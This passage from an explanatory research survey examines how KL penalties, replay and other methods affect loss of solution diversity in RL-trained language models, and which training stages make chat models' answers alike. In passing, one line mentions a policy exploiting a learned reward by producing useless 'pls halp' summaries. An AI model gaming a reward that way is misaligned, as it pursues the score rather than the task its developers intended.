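In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) show on a small scale how the penalty can hinder learning. They taught an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step, and then used reinforcement learning to extend this to eight digits. Success depended on a few tokens at the point where the model had to deal with the extra digit. With a standard penalty, the probability of the right token often fell back to its starting level. The model learned much better when the team weakened the penalty at tokens where the starting model was unsure, rather than removing it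 as the title suggests.

How much accuracy a penalty costs depends on its strength and form. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the accuracy of the best policy under the standard penalty, for a question that the reference model answers correctly with probability $q$:

$$\text{accuracy}=\sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{q}{1-q}+\frac{1}{\beta}\right)$$

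It also gives a formula for the reversed penalty, which measures the divergence in the other direction. With β at 0.1, the two formulas give:

| Reference model's accuracy | Standard penalty | Reversed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.98% | 92% |
| 1% | 99.6% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 69% | 90% |

With β at 0.001, all six figures would be 99.9 per cent or higher. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly found in practice that a β of 0.001 did not reduce accuracy, while a β of 0.1 lowered it by more than five percentage points. GRPO's usual penalty acts like the reversed one, so the formula may explain part of that drop.

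These results count against a strong penalty but, apart from the saving in memory, give little reason to remove a weak one. The *DAPO* results don't settle the question either, because removing the penalty is not among the five changes whose contributions the team lists. *DAPO* reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 50 per cent with the full recipe on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, compared with 30 per cent with plain GRPO.

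### Recipes that reset the reference model

Other developers kept the penalty because they wanted to train for longer. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the penalty kept entropy up more reliably than *DAPO*'s changes or a higher sampling temperature. The penalty also stabilised training and made the policy less likely to learn from misleading rewards.

However, the penalty grows as the policy improves and can eventually outweigh the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey since updated with later methods, describes how prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL) deals with this. Training with a fixed reference model stalls after a few hundred steps, so ProRL periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and restarts the optimiser, which calculates each update. *Scaling Up RL* uses the same procedure.

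Xiong and colleagues pointed out that repeated resets weaken the penalty. With a reward of 1 or 0, exact training would only move probability from wrong answers to correct ones, leaving the ratios among correct answers unchanged. In practice, a reset also locks in any loss of variety so far. If the probability of one correct solution has fallen from 40 to 1 per cent by the time of the reset, the new penalty keeps it near 1 per cent.

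Instead of resetting the reference model, a developer could keep the first one and lower β in each round, which in theory gives the same target. Ackermann and colleagues tried this in preference training. It worked better than a fixed β but not as well as resets, perhaps because resets keep the policy close to the good responses it found in the previous round.

### How equally good solutions drift apart

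A reward for correctness does not favour one correct solution over another. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as the KL penalty's weight β approaches zero, the target distribution becomes the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the relative probabilities of its correct answers unchanged.

Sampling noise can still push the policy towards one solution. Suppose the policy produces each of two correct solutions, A and B, with a probability of 0.4 and otherwise makes a mistake. By chance, a group of eight responses might contain four A's, two B's and two mistakes. The average reward is 0.75, so every correct response has an advantage of 0.25. Solution A gets a total push of 1.0, compared with 0.5 for solution B.

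A is now more common, so the next group will probably contain more A's than B's. If A's probability reaches 0.6 and B's falls to 0.2, an ordinary policy gradient reinforces A three times as strongly as B on average. Chance could just as easily have favoured B at the start, but once one solution is ahead, the updates tend to widen the gap. If B's probability falls to 0.01, 92 per cent of groups of eight contain no B, so training rarely reinforces it.

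*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* tests this in a simulation with 300 possible responses, including two sets of 20 correct ones that start out equally likely. Without sampling noise, the two sets stayed equally likely. With 8, 16 or 32 samples per update, their probabilities diverged, generally faster with fewer samples.

The simulation was then run 900 times with a KL penalty, using a β of 0.01 or 0.05 and sometimes starting with sets of unequal size. Within 1,000 steps, 92.4 per cent of the runs reached a point where one set would appear less than once per group on average. Only 2.6 per cent of those recovered in the next 200 updates. A weak penalty therefore did not prevent the loss, even though its target preserves the starting ratio.

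Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) show in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that noise can lower entropy even when the reward favours no response over another. They consider a policy that trains on its own samples with a reward of 1 for every response. If a probability of 0.5 moves to 0.4 or 0.6 with equal chance, its average is still 0.5, but the average entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats. Their proof requires entropy to be concave along every update, which may not always be true of a real network.

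When a network cannot represent the ideal policy, training with a small β can also favour a narrower one. In an example from Dymetman, three of five possible responses are correct. One policy the network can represent is correct 93 per cent of the time and keeps the reference model's ratios among correct answers. Another is correct 98 per cent of the time but gives the same answer in 88 per cent of responses. The narrower policy's reward is 0.05 higher, and its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.78 nats higher. It therefore scores higher on the penalised objective whenever β is below about 0.064.

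*DAPO* reports that some groups of responses became nearly identical in early runs with PPO and GRPO. It attributes this partly to the limit on each update, which lets a token's probability grow by at most 20 per cent. A rare token at 0.01 can then rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. Raising the limit to 28 per cent kept entropy higher and increased the AIME score from 36 to 38 per cent.

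### Success in one try and in many

Training can raise the success rate for a single attempt while lowering the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. Suppose a policy solves one problem half the time and another 10 per cent of the time. Its average success rate is 30 per cent with one attempt and 78 per cent with eight. If training makes it always solve the first problem and never the second, the average becomes 50 per cent with either one attempt or eight.

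The adaptive replay study measured both rates on six sets of maths problems, using small Qwen2.5 models. The table shows the averages. The last column is for adaptive replay, a repair described below.

| Model and number of tries | Before training | GRPO | Adaptive replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, one try | 20.9% | 24.8% | 24.9% |
| 0.5 billion, eight tries | 44.2% | 45.4% | 46.9% |
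| 1.5 billion, one try | 36.7% | 37.9% | 41.2% |
| 1.5 billion, eight tries | 59.9% | 60.2% | 61.1% |

GRPO improved success in one try more than success in eight tries. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the smaller model's success in one try rose from 46.9 to 52.7 per cent, but its success in eight tries fell from 77.6 to 75.5 per cent. These runs included a KL penalty, so they don't show the effect of dropping it.

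Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with and without the penalty for 20 passes through a maths dataset. The model trained without the penalty was more accurate on problems like those in its training data, but its success rate over repeated attempts fell sharply on Apex 2025, a much harder set.

### Solution mode collapse

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, an October 2026 study, introduced ModeBench to test whether a model can solve the same problem in different ways, which success over many tries doesn't show. ModeBench's five kinds of task are graph colouring, arithmetic puzzles, Python programs, algebra and choosing ingredients under constraints. A program checks whether each response is correct and identifies which solution it uses, so rewording a solution doesn't count as variety.

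The study's main measure is the probability that two correct responses use different solutions:

$$\text{PCMD}=1-\sum_c q_c^2$$

Here $q_c$ is the share of correct responses that use solution $c$, and PCMD stands for pairwise correct-mode diversity. PCMD is 0 if every correct response uses the same solution, 0.5 for an even split between two solutions, and 0.18 for a 90–10 split. Producing more correct answers does not by itself raise PCMD.

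The team trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters and a Falcon3 model with 1 billion. For the 3-billion-parameter model, they compared PCMD before and after training with three methods on all five kinds of task, using five random seeds. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, this model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way, compared with as few as 22 after training with Dr. GRPO.

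Seven commercial and openly released models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, also showed little variety. Their PCMD averaged 0.232 on the three easier levels, where they answered 99.1 per cent of questions correctly. The most varied model with fewer than 2 billion parameters had a PCMD of 0.570 but answered only 27.3 per cent of its questions correctly.

GPT-5.6 Sol coloured all 128 graphs at the third level correctly in each of eight attempts, but produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings per graph. The Python problems have several hundred possible solutions on average, but the model had found only one to four even after 512 attempts.

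The results for the small models show that this kind of training can narrow the range of solutions a model produces. The results for the larger models cannot show the cause, because the team did not test versions from before and after reinforcement learning. A model may also repeat the simplest solution because the question doesn't require a different one.

### When lower entropy is no loss

Falling entropy during training need not mean that a model has lost useful variety. Huang and colleagues split a policy's entropy according to whether its answers are correct. If $\rho$ is its accuracy on a prompt, then

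$$H(\pi)=h(\rho)+\rho\,H(\pi^+)+(1-\rho)\,H(\pi^-)$$

Here $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the policy's distributions over correct and wrong answers, and $h(\rho)$ is the entropy of whether an answer is correct, which is at most 0.69 nats. The team found that wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones.

Suppose correct answers have an entropy of 20 nats and wrong ones 80. If accuracy rises from 30 to 80 per cent and neither distribution changes, total entropy falls from 62.6 to 32.5 nats. The policy's correct answers are as varied as before, and entropy falls only because it makes fewer mistakes.

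This is a good reason not to treat total entropy as a measure of collapse, but it does not explain all the results. Huang and colleagues themselves say that fewer mistakes cannot account for lower success over many tries. Fewer mistakes also cannot explain the fall in PCMD, which counts only correct answers.

### Penalising drift only among correct answers

An ordinary KL penalty discourages a policy from dropping wrong answers as well as correct ones. Two 2026 proposals apply the penalty only to the distribution over correct answers, so the policy can become more accurate without being penalized.

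Huang and colleagues call their version conditional KL, or CKL. For each correct response in a group, the program calculates the log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, then subtracts the average log ratio of the group's correct responses. If three correct responses have log ratios of 3, 1 and 0.5, the average is 1.5 and the differences are 1.5, −0.5 and −1. With β at 0.1, the first response's reward falls by 0.15, while the others' rewards rise by 0.05 and 0.1. If all three had become more likely by the same factor, their rewards would not change.

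The *Plasticity-Preserving* paper calls its version correctness-conditioned KL, or CoKL. It measures the divergence in the other direction, from the reference model's correct answers to the policy's. Before training, the reference model answers a set of prompts, and the program stores the correct responses. Training then makes the stored responses more likely and the policy's correct responses to the same prompts less likely. These effects cancel when the two distributions match. The reference model does not have to stay in memory during training, but the policy has to generate extra responses.

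Both methods aim to preserve the reference model's ratios among correct answers, so neither makes a rare solution more common than it was at the start. MARA instead adjusts rewards to make all good responses equally likely.

### Matching a distribution

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a target for how the model should share probability among the responses in each sampled group. A response's target share is proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $r$ is its reward and a smaller $\alpha$ favours high rewards more strongly. With $\alpha$ at 1 and rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the target shares are 37, 37, 13 and 13 per cent.

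The program compares these targets with the shares implied by the policy's average log probability per token. Averaging per token keeps long responses from being at a disadvantage. The program then adds the squared differences to the GRPO loss. If one correct response is much more likely than another, this term pushes them towards equal shares.

Li and colleagues attribute collapse to the direction of the KL divergence, but GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this explanation. The method could still help even if the explanation is wrong, because it directly compares responses with equal rewards. However, it compares only responses in the current group, so it cannot bring back a solution the policy has stopped producing.

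### Replaying earlier solutions

Replay trains the policy on stored correct solutions, including ones it no longer produces. For adaptive replay, the starting model answers each training problem 128 times, and the program keeps up to three of the correct responses, choosing those that differ most in meaning. Training reinforces a stored response only if its tokens have become less likely on average than under the starting model.

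Within that response, the tokens that have lost the most probability get the most weight. A token whose probability has halved gets a weight of 0.5, and one whose probability has fallen to a tenth gets 0.9. Without the check on the whole response, the policy stayed close to the starting model and its accuracy improved less.

The ModeBench team's method, Re:Max, instead stores one example of each solution the first time the policy finds it during training, then trains on all the stored solutions equally. A solution that appeared once therefore counts as much in training as one that appeared a hundred times. This requires a program that can detect when two responses use the same solution, which is much harder for essays than for graph colourings.

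### Tests and costs in accuracy

| Method | Main test | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| CKL | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, maths | More accurate than an ordinary penalty that preserved similar variety |
| CoKL | Qwen3 with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, maths then chat | Learned chat slightly better than an unpenalised policy and forgot less maths |
| Distribution matching | Text-based optimisation problems | Solution quality of 43.9%, against 40.1% for GRPO |
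| Adaptive replay | Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, maths | Higher average success than GRPO in one and eight tries |
| Re:Max | Qwen2.5-0.5B, ModeBench | Success in eight tries 90% higher than with Dr. GRPO, relative to its rate |

None of these methods had lower average accuracy than its main baseline, but the tests measured different things. The CoKL experiments with language models tested whether the policy forgot maths while it learned to chat, but not whether its solutions varied. Across the three model sizes, CoKL prevented 72, 75 and 46 per cent of the drop in maths scores caused by training without a penalty. Direct evidence that CoKL preserves different solutions comes from a small simulation.

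The ordinary penalty also gave an odd result in that study, where the 4-billion-parameter model's loss in maths was more than four times as large with the penalty as without one. This suggests that training with the penalty became unstable, so CoKL probably looks better in this comparison than it would against a stable run.

The evidence for distribution matching is also indirect, because the score measures how close solutions come to the best known one, and a policy could improve its score without producing more kinds of solution. Li and colleagues also report gains of 2.0 per cent on maths and 2.3 per cent on other tasks.

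Re:Max has the most direct evidence, reporting 1.9 times as many effective solutions as Dr. GRPO and higher accuracy. It also compares replay with ordinary KL penalties of different strengths. A stronger penalty preserved more variety but made the model less likely to succeed within eight tries. On average, a penalty strong enough to match replay's variety reduced accuracy. For Python and ingredient problems, though, the starting model was already varied enough for the KL penalty to do better than replay.

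### Narrow but correct

A policy that exploits a learned reward can settle on useless text, such as the "pls halp" summaries. A policy trained with a reliable checker still gives correct answers after it collapses. Someone who needs one valid colouring of a graph loses nothing if the model always produces the same one.

The loss of variety matters more during training. A policy that tries the same approach every time is less likely to solve problems where that approach fails, and GRPO gets no signal from the reward when the responses in a group are all wrong or all correct. The ModeBench team found that Re:Max increased the share of groups the policy could learn from.

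Variety also matters when a user's circumstances change. The team took eight answers from each policy, removed an option from the task, such as an ingredient or a colour, and checked the answers again. On all five kinds of task, policies trained with replay were more likely to have an answer that still worked. When none of the eight worked, these policies needed fewer further attempts to find one that did.

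## How much of chat models' sameness comes from reward training

Chat models from different companies often give similar answers, and people usually blame reinforcement learning. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse*, for example, describes a severe loss of diversity as a side effect of preference training. The growth equation makes this explanation plausible, but developers pretrain and fine-tune a chat model before they apply any reward, and either stage could also make its answers alike.

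### The model that started the argument

The 2022 forum post *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which also reported the wedding-party policy, helped spread this explanation. Its main subject was text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model strongly favoured 97. The author linked this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but later added a correction saying that OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on samples that people had rated highly.

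The correction doesn't rule out human preferences as a cause. Choosing highly rated samples also selects for reward, and the author suggested that some of the samples came from models trained with reinforcement learning.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up post from the AI safety company Conjecture, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. This model did not favour 97 when asked for a random number. The base model did not consistently have the highest entropy across the post's five prompts, which were two from the original post, another request for a random number, and two that imitated a Python session and a command line. The post also retried a story prompt on which text-davinci-002 tended to make the narrator leave, and an older base model, davinci, gave that ending in six of ten samples.

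The post argues that a KL penalty keeps a model's entropy close to the base model's, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no such limit. In practice, a penalty of typical strength still allows a large fall in entropy. Random numbers are also a narrow test because they measure the spread of a single token. One reader pointed out in a reply that such a test would miss the wedding stories. The same reader found text-davinci-003 much harder than text-davinci-002 to steer away from its stock style of verse.

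### Following one model through its stages

Comparing checkpoints of a single model gives better evidence. In 2023 experiments by Kirk and colleagues, reinforcement learning reduced the variety of a 7-billion-parameter model's summaries despite a KL penalty. But they measured the reduction relative to the supervised model, so it doesn't include any variety that supervised training had already removed.

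Karouzos and colleagues also measured the pretrained model. Their 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 include three lines of training from the same base:

- **Think** trains on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then goes through direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning.
- **Instruct** starts from Think's supervised checkpoint and trains on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, followed by its own DPO stage and the same kind of reinforcement learning.
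- **RL-Zero** goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, in separate versions for mathematics, code, instruction following and general tasks.

The team sampled 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table shows how much this diversity changed at each stage, in percentage points, with the base model's diversity set at 100%.

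| Line | Supervised training | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

Supervised training caused the largest loss of diversity in both full lines, but it can also restore diversity. Instruct began from a checkpoint with 38 per cent of the base model's diversity, and supervised training on the broader data raised this to 62 per cent.

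Reinforcement learning had little effect on average diversity, even without a KL penalty. The clear exception was GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, where it reduced Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37 per cent of the base model's. RL-Zero may have stayed varied because its training changed it so little. Its versions solved 50 to 61 per cent of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think.

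The order of the stages matters too. Think and Instruct ended with similar diversity, although nearly all of Think's drop came during supervised training and about a third of Instruct's came during DPO. When an early stage reduces diversity, later stages have less to remove. Think's results therefore don't show how reinforcement learning would affect a model whose responses were still varied.

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think regained a little variety because, with no KL penalty, the policy could return to responses that earlier stages had suppressed. They did not test this by training a version with a penalty. The explanation does fit the formula for the target distribution, because a penalty that holds a policy near a collapsed reference model also preserves the collapse.

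### Sameness in the pretrained model

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that supervised training mostly reveals preferences that a model learned in pretraining. They sampled 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of Tülu 3, another openly released family. After supervised training, the responses already had an average cosine similarity above 0.7 for most prompts, and later training stages raised it only modestly.

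A cosine of 0.7 is less striking than it seems, because Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar median for answers with different ideas. The comparison between stages is still useful, since it doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

To find out where the sameness came from, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five topics they later tested, but the model still tended to use one particular comparison for four of them. When they added one example per topic that used this comparison, it appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of samples. The model did not learn to use implausible comparisons, such as time as a sandwich, from one example per topic.

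The team's conclusion that supervised data can amplify a preference but not introduce one is too strong. In their own further test, five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor in a dataset of only about a thousand examples were enough to teach it to the model.

They also found that a prompt alone could make base models repetitive. Llama 3.1 gave varied comparisons when asked to complete "Here is a metaphor about time". When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", the model compared time to a river in 87 per cent of samples. With the same opening, the Olmo 3 base model compared time to a thief in 85 per cent.

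These base models had received no reward training, but their pretraining data may have included text from reward-trained chatbots. Fortier and colleagues suggest something similar for a third model, Qwen3, which needed less prompting to converge. Some of a base model's sameness may therefore come from other companies' post-training.

*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also found part of the effect before post-training. The researchers gave four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model the openings of *New Yorker* stories and compared the continuations with the originals. They measured how much the changes in meaning between consecutive sentences varied in size. Human writers mix small changes with sudden jumps. Compared with the human text, this variation was 8 per cent lower for the base model, 15 per cent lower after supervised training and about 22 per cent lower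 by the later stages.

By this measure, the base model already had about a third of the final gap. The supervised step is harder to interpret because the base model received only the story, while the later checkpoints received an instruction in a chat format. The measure also describes only flatness within one story, and a model could write uneven stories that all had the same plot.

### The lighthouse keeper called Elias

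How often a pattern appears in the training data doesn't always explain how often a model produces it. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. They used five simple prompts, such as "Write a story." At least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "keeper" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3 per cent of the stories.

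"Elias" appeared 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories. In the stories within Olmo 3's post-training data, the rate was 53, and in a collection of recent novels it was about 3. The 11 words were more common in the data for later stages:

| Stage | Stories in the data | Stories with at least one of the words |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO, preferred responses only | 6,876 | 8.0% |
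| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

This points towards preference and reward data, but even in that data about nine stories in ten contain none of the words. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the other stories, leaving the lighthouse keeper as a safe choice. They did not compare stories from successive checkpoints, so their results don't show which training stage turned a small minority of examples into the usual output.

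### Different words, similar meaning

Texts can become more alike in meaning while their wording becomes more varied, as Olmo 3's stories did. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) similarly found that, in writing collected over time, language models used a wider vocabulary than people, but the meaning and emotion of their writing changed much less.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether responses contradicted one another, which neither wording nor embedding distance shows directly. On PRISM, a set of questions about values and contested topics, Think lost 78 per cent of the base model's diversity of meaning. Yet on average its answers contradicted one another more than they agreed, while Instruct's did not. The team could not tell whether Think's answers still express different opinions in similar language or are just inconsistent.

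### Keeping variety through supervised training

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) examines how model size affects the loss of variety by comparing base and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote stories, and a language model labelled features such as the setting, genre and main character's name. The stories became more varied with size among base models, but usually less varied among instruction-tuned models. In the team's own supervised training runs, adding training examples also reduced variety.

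Their explanation separates the choice of what to write from the writing itself. If $z$ is a short description of a response's content, the probability of a response is

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z R(z\mid x)\,Q(y\mid x,z)$$

Here $R$ is the distribution over descriptions, and $Q$ is the distribution over responses that fit a given description. Developers want supervised training to improve $Q$. But if most of the example stories have similar plots, training also narrows $R$.

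The team's method, annotation-anchored training, tries to change only $Q$:

1. During pretraining, each document follows a set of annotations, such as its topic and the main action.
2. During supervised training, the examples also include annotations, but the loss ignores them, so the model learns how to write a response without learning which annotations to choose.
3. When a user sends a prompt, the model first samples annotations and then writes a response to match.

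In the best results, models trained this way lost about a sixth as much diversity as models with standard supervised training. On the story test, a 2.5-billion-parameter version closed about 85 per cent of the gap with its base model. Excluding the annotations from the loss doesn't fully preserve how the model chooses them, because training on the responses still changes parameters that affect that choice. The method also requires annotated pretraining documents, so developers can't simply apply it to a finished base model.

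### When a default resists instructions

A model that gives the same answer by default might still give a different one when asked. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (October 2026), Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer tested whether narrow training affects both a model's default answers and its ability to give others when asked. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, each reflecting one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side, covering both sides of six values.

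With supervised training, which used no reward, the models chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions early in the first pass through the data. As training continued, they also became worse at taking the other side when explicitly prompted to, even on topics left out of training. Both effects also appeared with DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and reinforcement learning on Llama 3.1.

After the same number of training steps, models trained with a weaker KL penalty towards the starting model were harder to steer, both in reinforcement learning and in DPO. This is direct evidence that a weak penalty can reduce steerability as well as the variety of default answers.

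Most failures occurred on questions where the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. The team then trained the Llama models only to match answers to views. Their success rates at this and at following instructions to take either side rose from near zero to over 90 per cent, while their default answers mostly stayed the same. Some of the recovery may be due to the similarity between the prompts for the two tasks.

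To control the default itself, Dierking and colleagues propose a second penalty for departing from a chosen mix of perspectives. If $p$ is the mix under the usual penalised target, $q$ is the chosen mix and $\kappa$ is the weight of the new penalty, the best policy expresses perspective $s$ in proportion to

$$p(s)^{\beta/(\beta+\kappa)}\;q(s)^{\kappa/(\beta+\kappa)}$$

Suppose reward training would produce one view 95 per cent of the time and another 5 per cent, but the developer wants an even split. If the two penalties have equal weight, the model produces the views 81 and 19 per cent of the time. The relative probabilities of responses expressing the same view don't change. In two preliminary tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a practical version of the method moved the mix closer to its target while increasing the reward on a separate value.

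These experiments deliberately trained on one side of each question, mostly in a multiple-choice format. Commercial training combines many goals, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in released models.

### When narrowing helps

Some loss of variety is useful. If a model assigns a claim an 80 per cent chance of being true, answering "probably" every time is more helpful than answering "yes" in four conversations out of five and "no" in the fifth. Dierking and colleagues accept that a narrow default can be sensible, provided the user can override it. For example, an assistant might suggest a recipe with meat, but should change it if the user turns out to be vegan.

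Narrowing can also remove bad answers. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Karouzos and colleagues attributed less than 10 per cent of the fall in diversity to narrowing among correct solutions. A language model judge preferred stories by the Think and Instruct models to those by the base model in more than 97 per cent of comparisons.

Sameness is a drawback when someone needs several different attempts. Majority voting, which takes the most common of 16 answers, raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4. Think had less room to improve, but the pattern also held between models of equal accuracy. On algebra problems, RL-Zero's mathematics version and Think with its reasoning turned off both solved about 49 per cent. Voting added 15 points for the RL-Zero model, whose answers were more varied, and 7 for Think. On questions designed around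 common misconceptions, voting lowered accuracy for all the models.

Many people who use chat models for creative work may receive the same ideas. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) compared responses to creativity tests from a group of language models and a group of people, and the models' responses varied much less, so switching to another company's model may not help much. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, warn that repeated exposure to similar outputs could make human thought more uniform.

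Schaeffer and colleagues don't think the Hivemind study establishes this, partly because it included no human responses for comparison. They also found that the study's best-known example, metaphors about time, was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested. Changing the prompt reliably increased diversity, which suggests users can recover some of the variety.

A model that gives a narrow range of answers can leave out reasonable views on contested questions. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that uniform output could narrow public debate and make less common forms of language less visible. Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that the value of variation depends on whether the goal is factual accuracy, usefulness to the user, representation of different groups or safety. A single diversity score can't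 separate these goals.

### What each stage contributed

For Olmo 3, the share due to reward training depends on whether DPO counts as reward training, since it trains on preferences without a separate reward model. If it does, DPO and reinforcement learning together account for 28 of the 66 points that Instruct lost, or 42 per cent. Reinforcement learning alone accounts for 8 per cent. In Think, the changes from DPO and reinforcement learning cancel out, so supervised training accounts for the whole drop.

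Some of the variety lost in supervised training may still have been lost because of reward training. DeepSeek-R1, which generated some of Think's training examples, had itself been trained with reinforcement learning. If that training narrowed its answers, Think could have learned the same narrow range by imitation. A comparison of Think's checkpoints would attribute that narrowing to supervised training. OpenAI's goblins may have spread between models in a similar way.

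It is less certain how much a missing KL penalty contributes. Karouzos and colleagues saw little average change in variety when Olmo was trained by reinforcement learning without the penalty, while Mukobi and colleagues saw much more repetitive wording without it. These results are compatible because the rewards were different. Olmo's rewards came from automatic checks, which usually accept many kinds of answer, whereas Mukobi and colleagues used a learned reward model, which can score one style higher throughout. Neither experiment shows how much variety a penalty would preserve in a full commercial training process.

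To measure how much of a chat model's sameness comes from reward training, a company would have to train the same supervised model with several KL weights, including zero. Companies seldom publish their KL weights, reward models or intermediate checkpoints. In 2023, Casper and colleagues called for companies to disclose more about how they train on human feedback. Outside researchers can run the comparison on open models, but they can't assume the results hold for commercial systems trained with different data and rewards.
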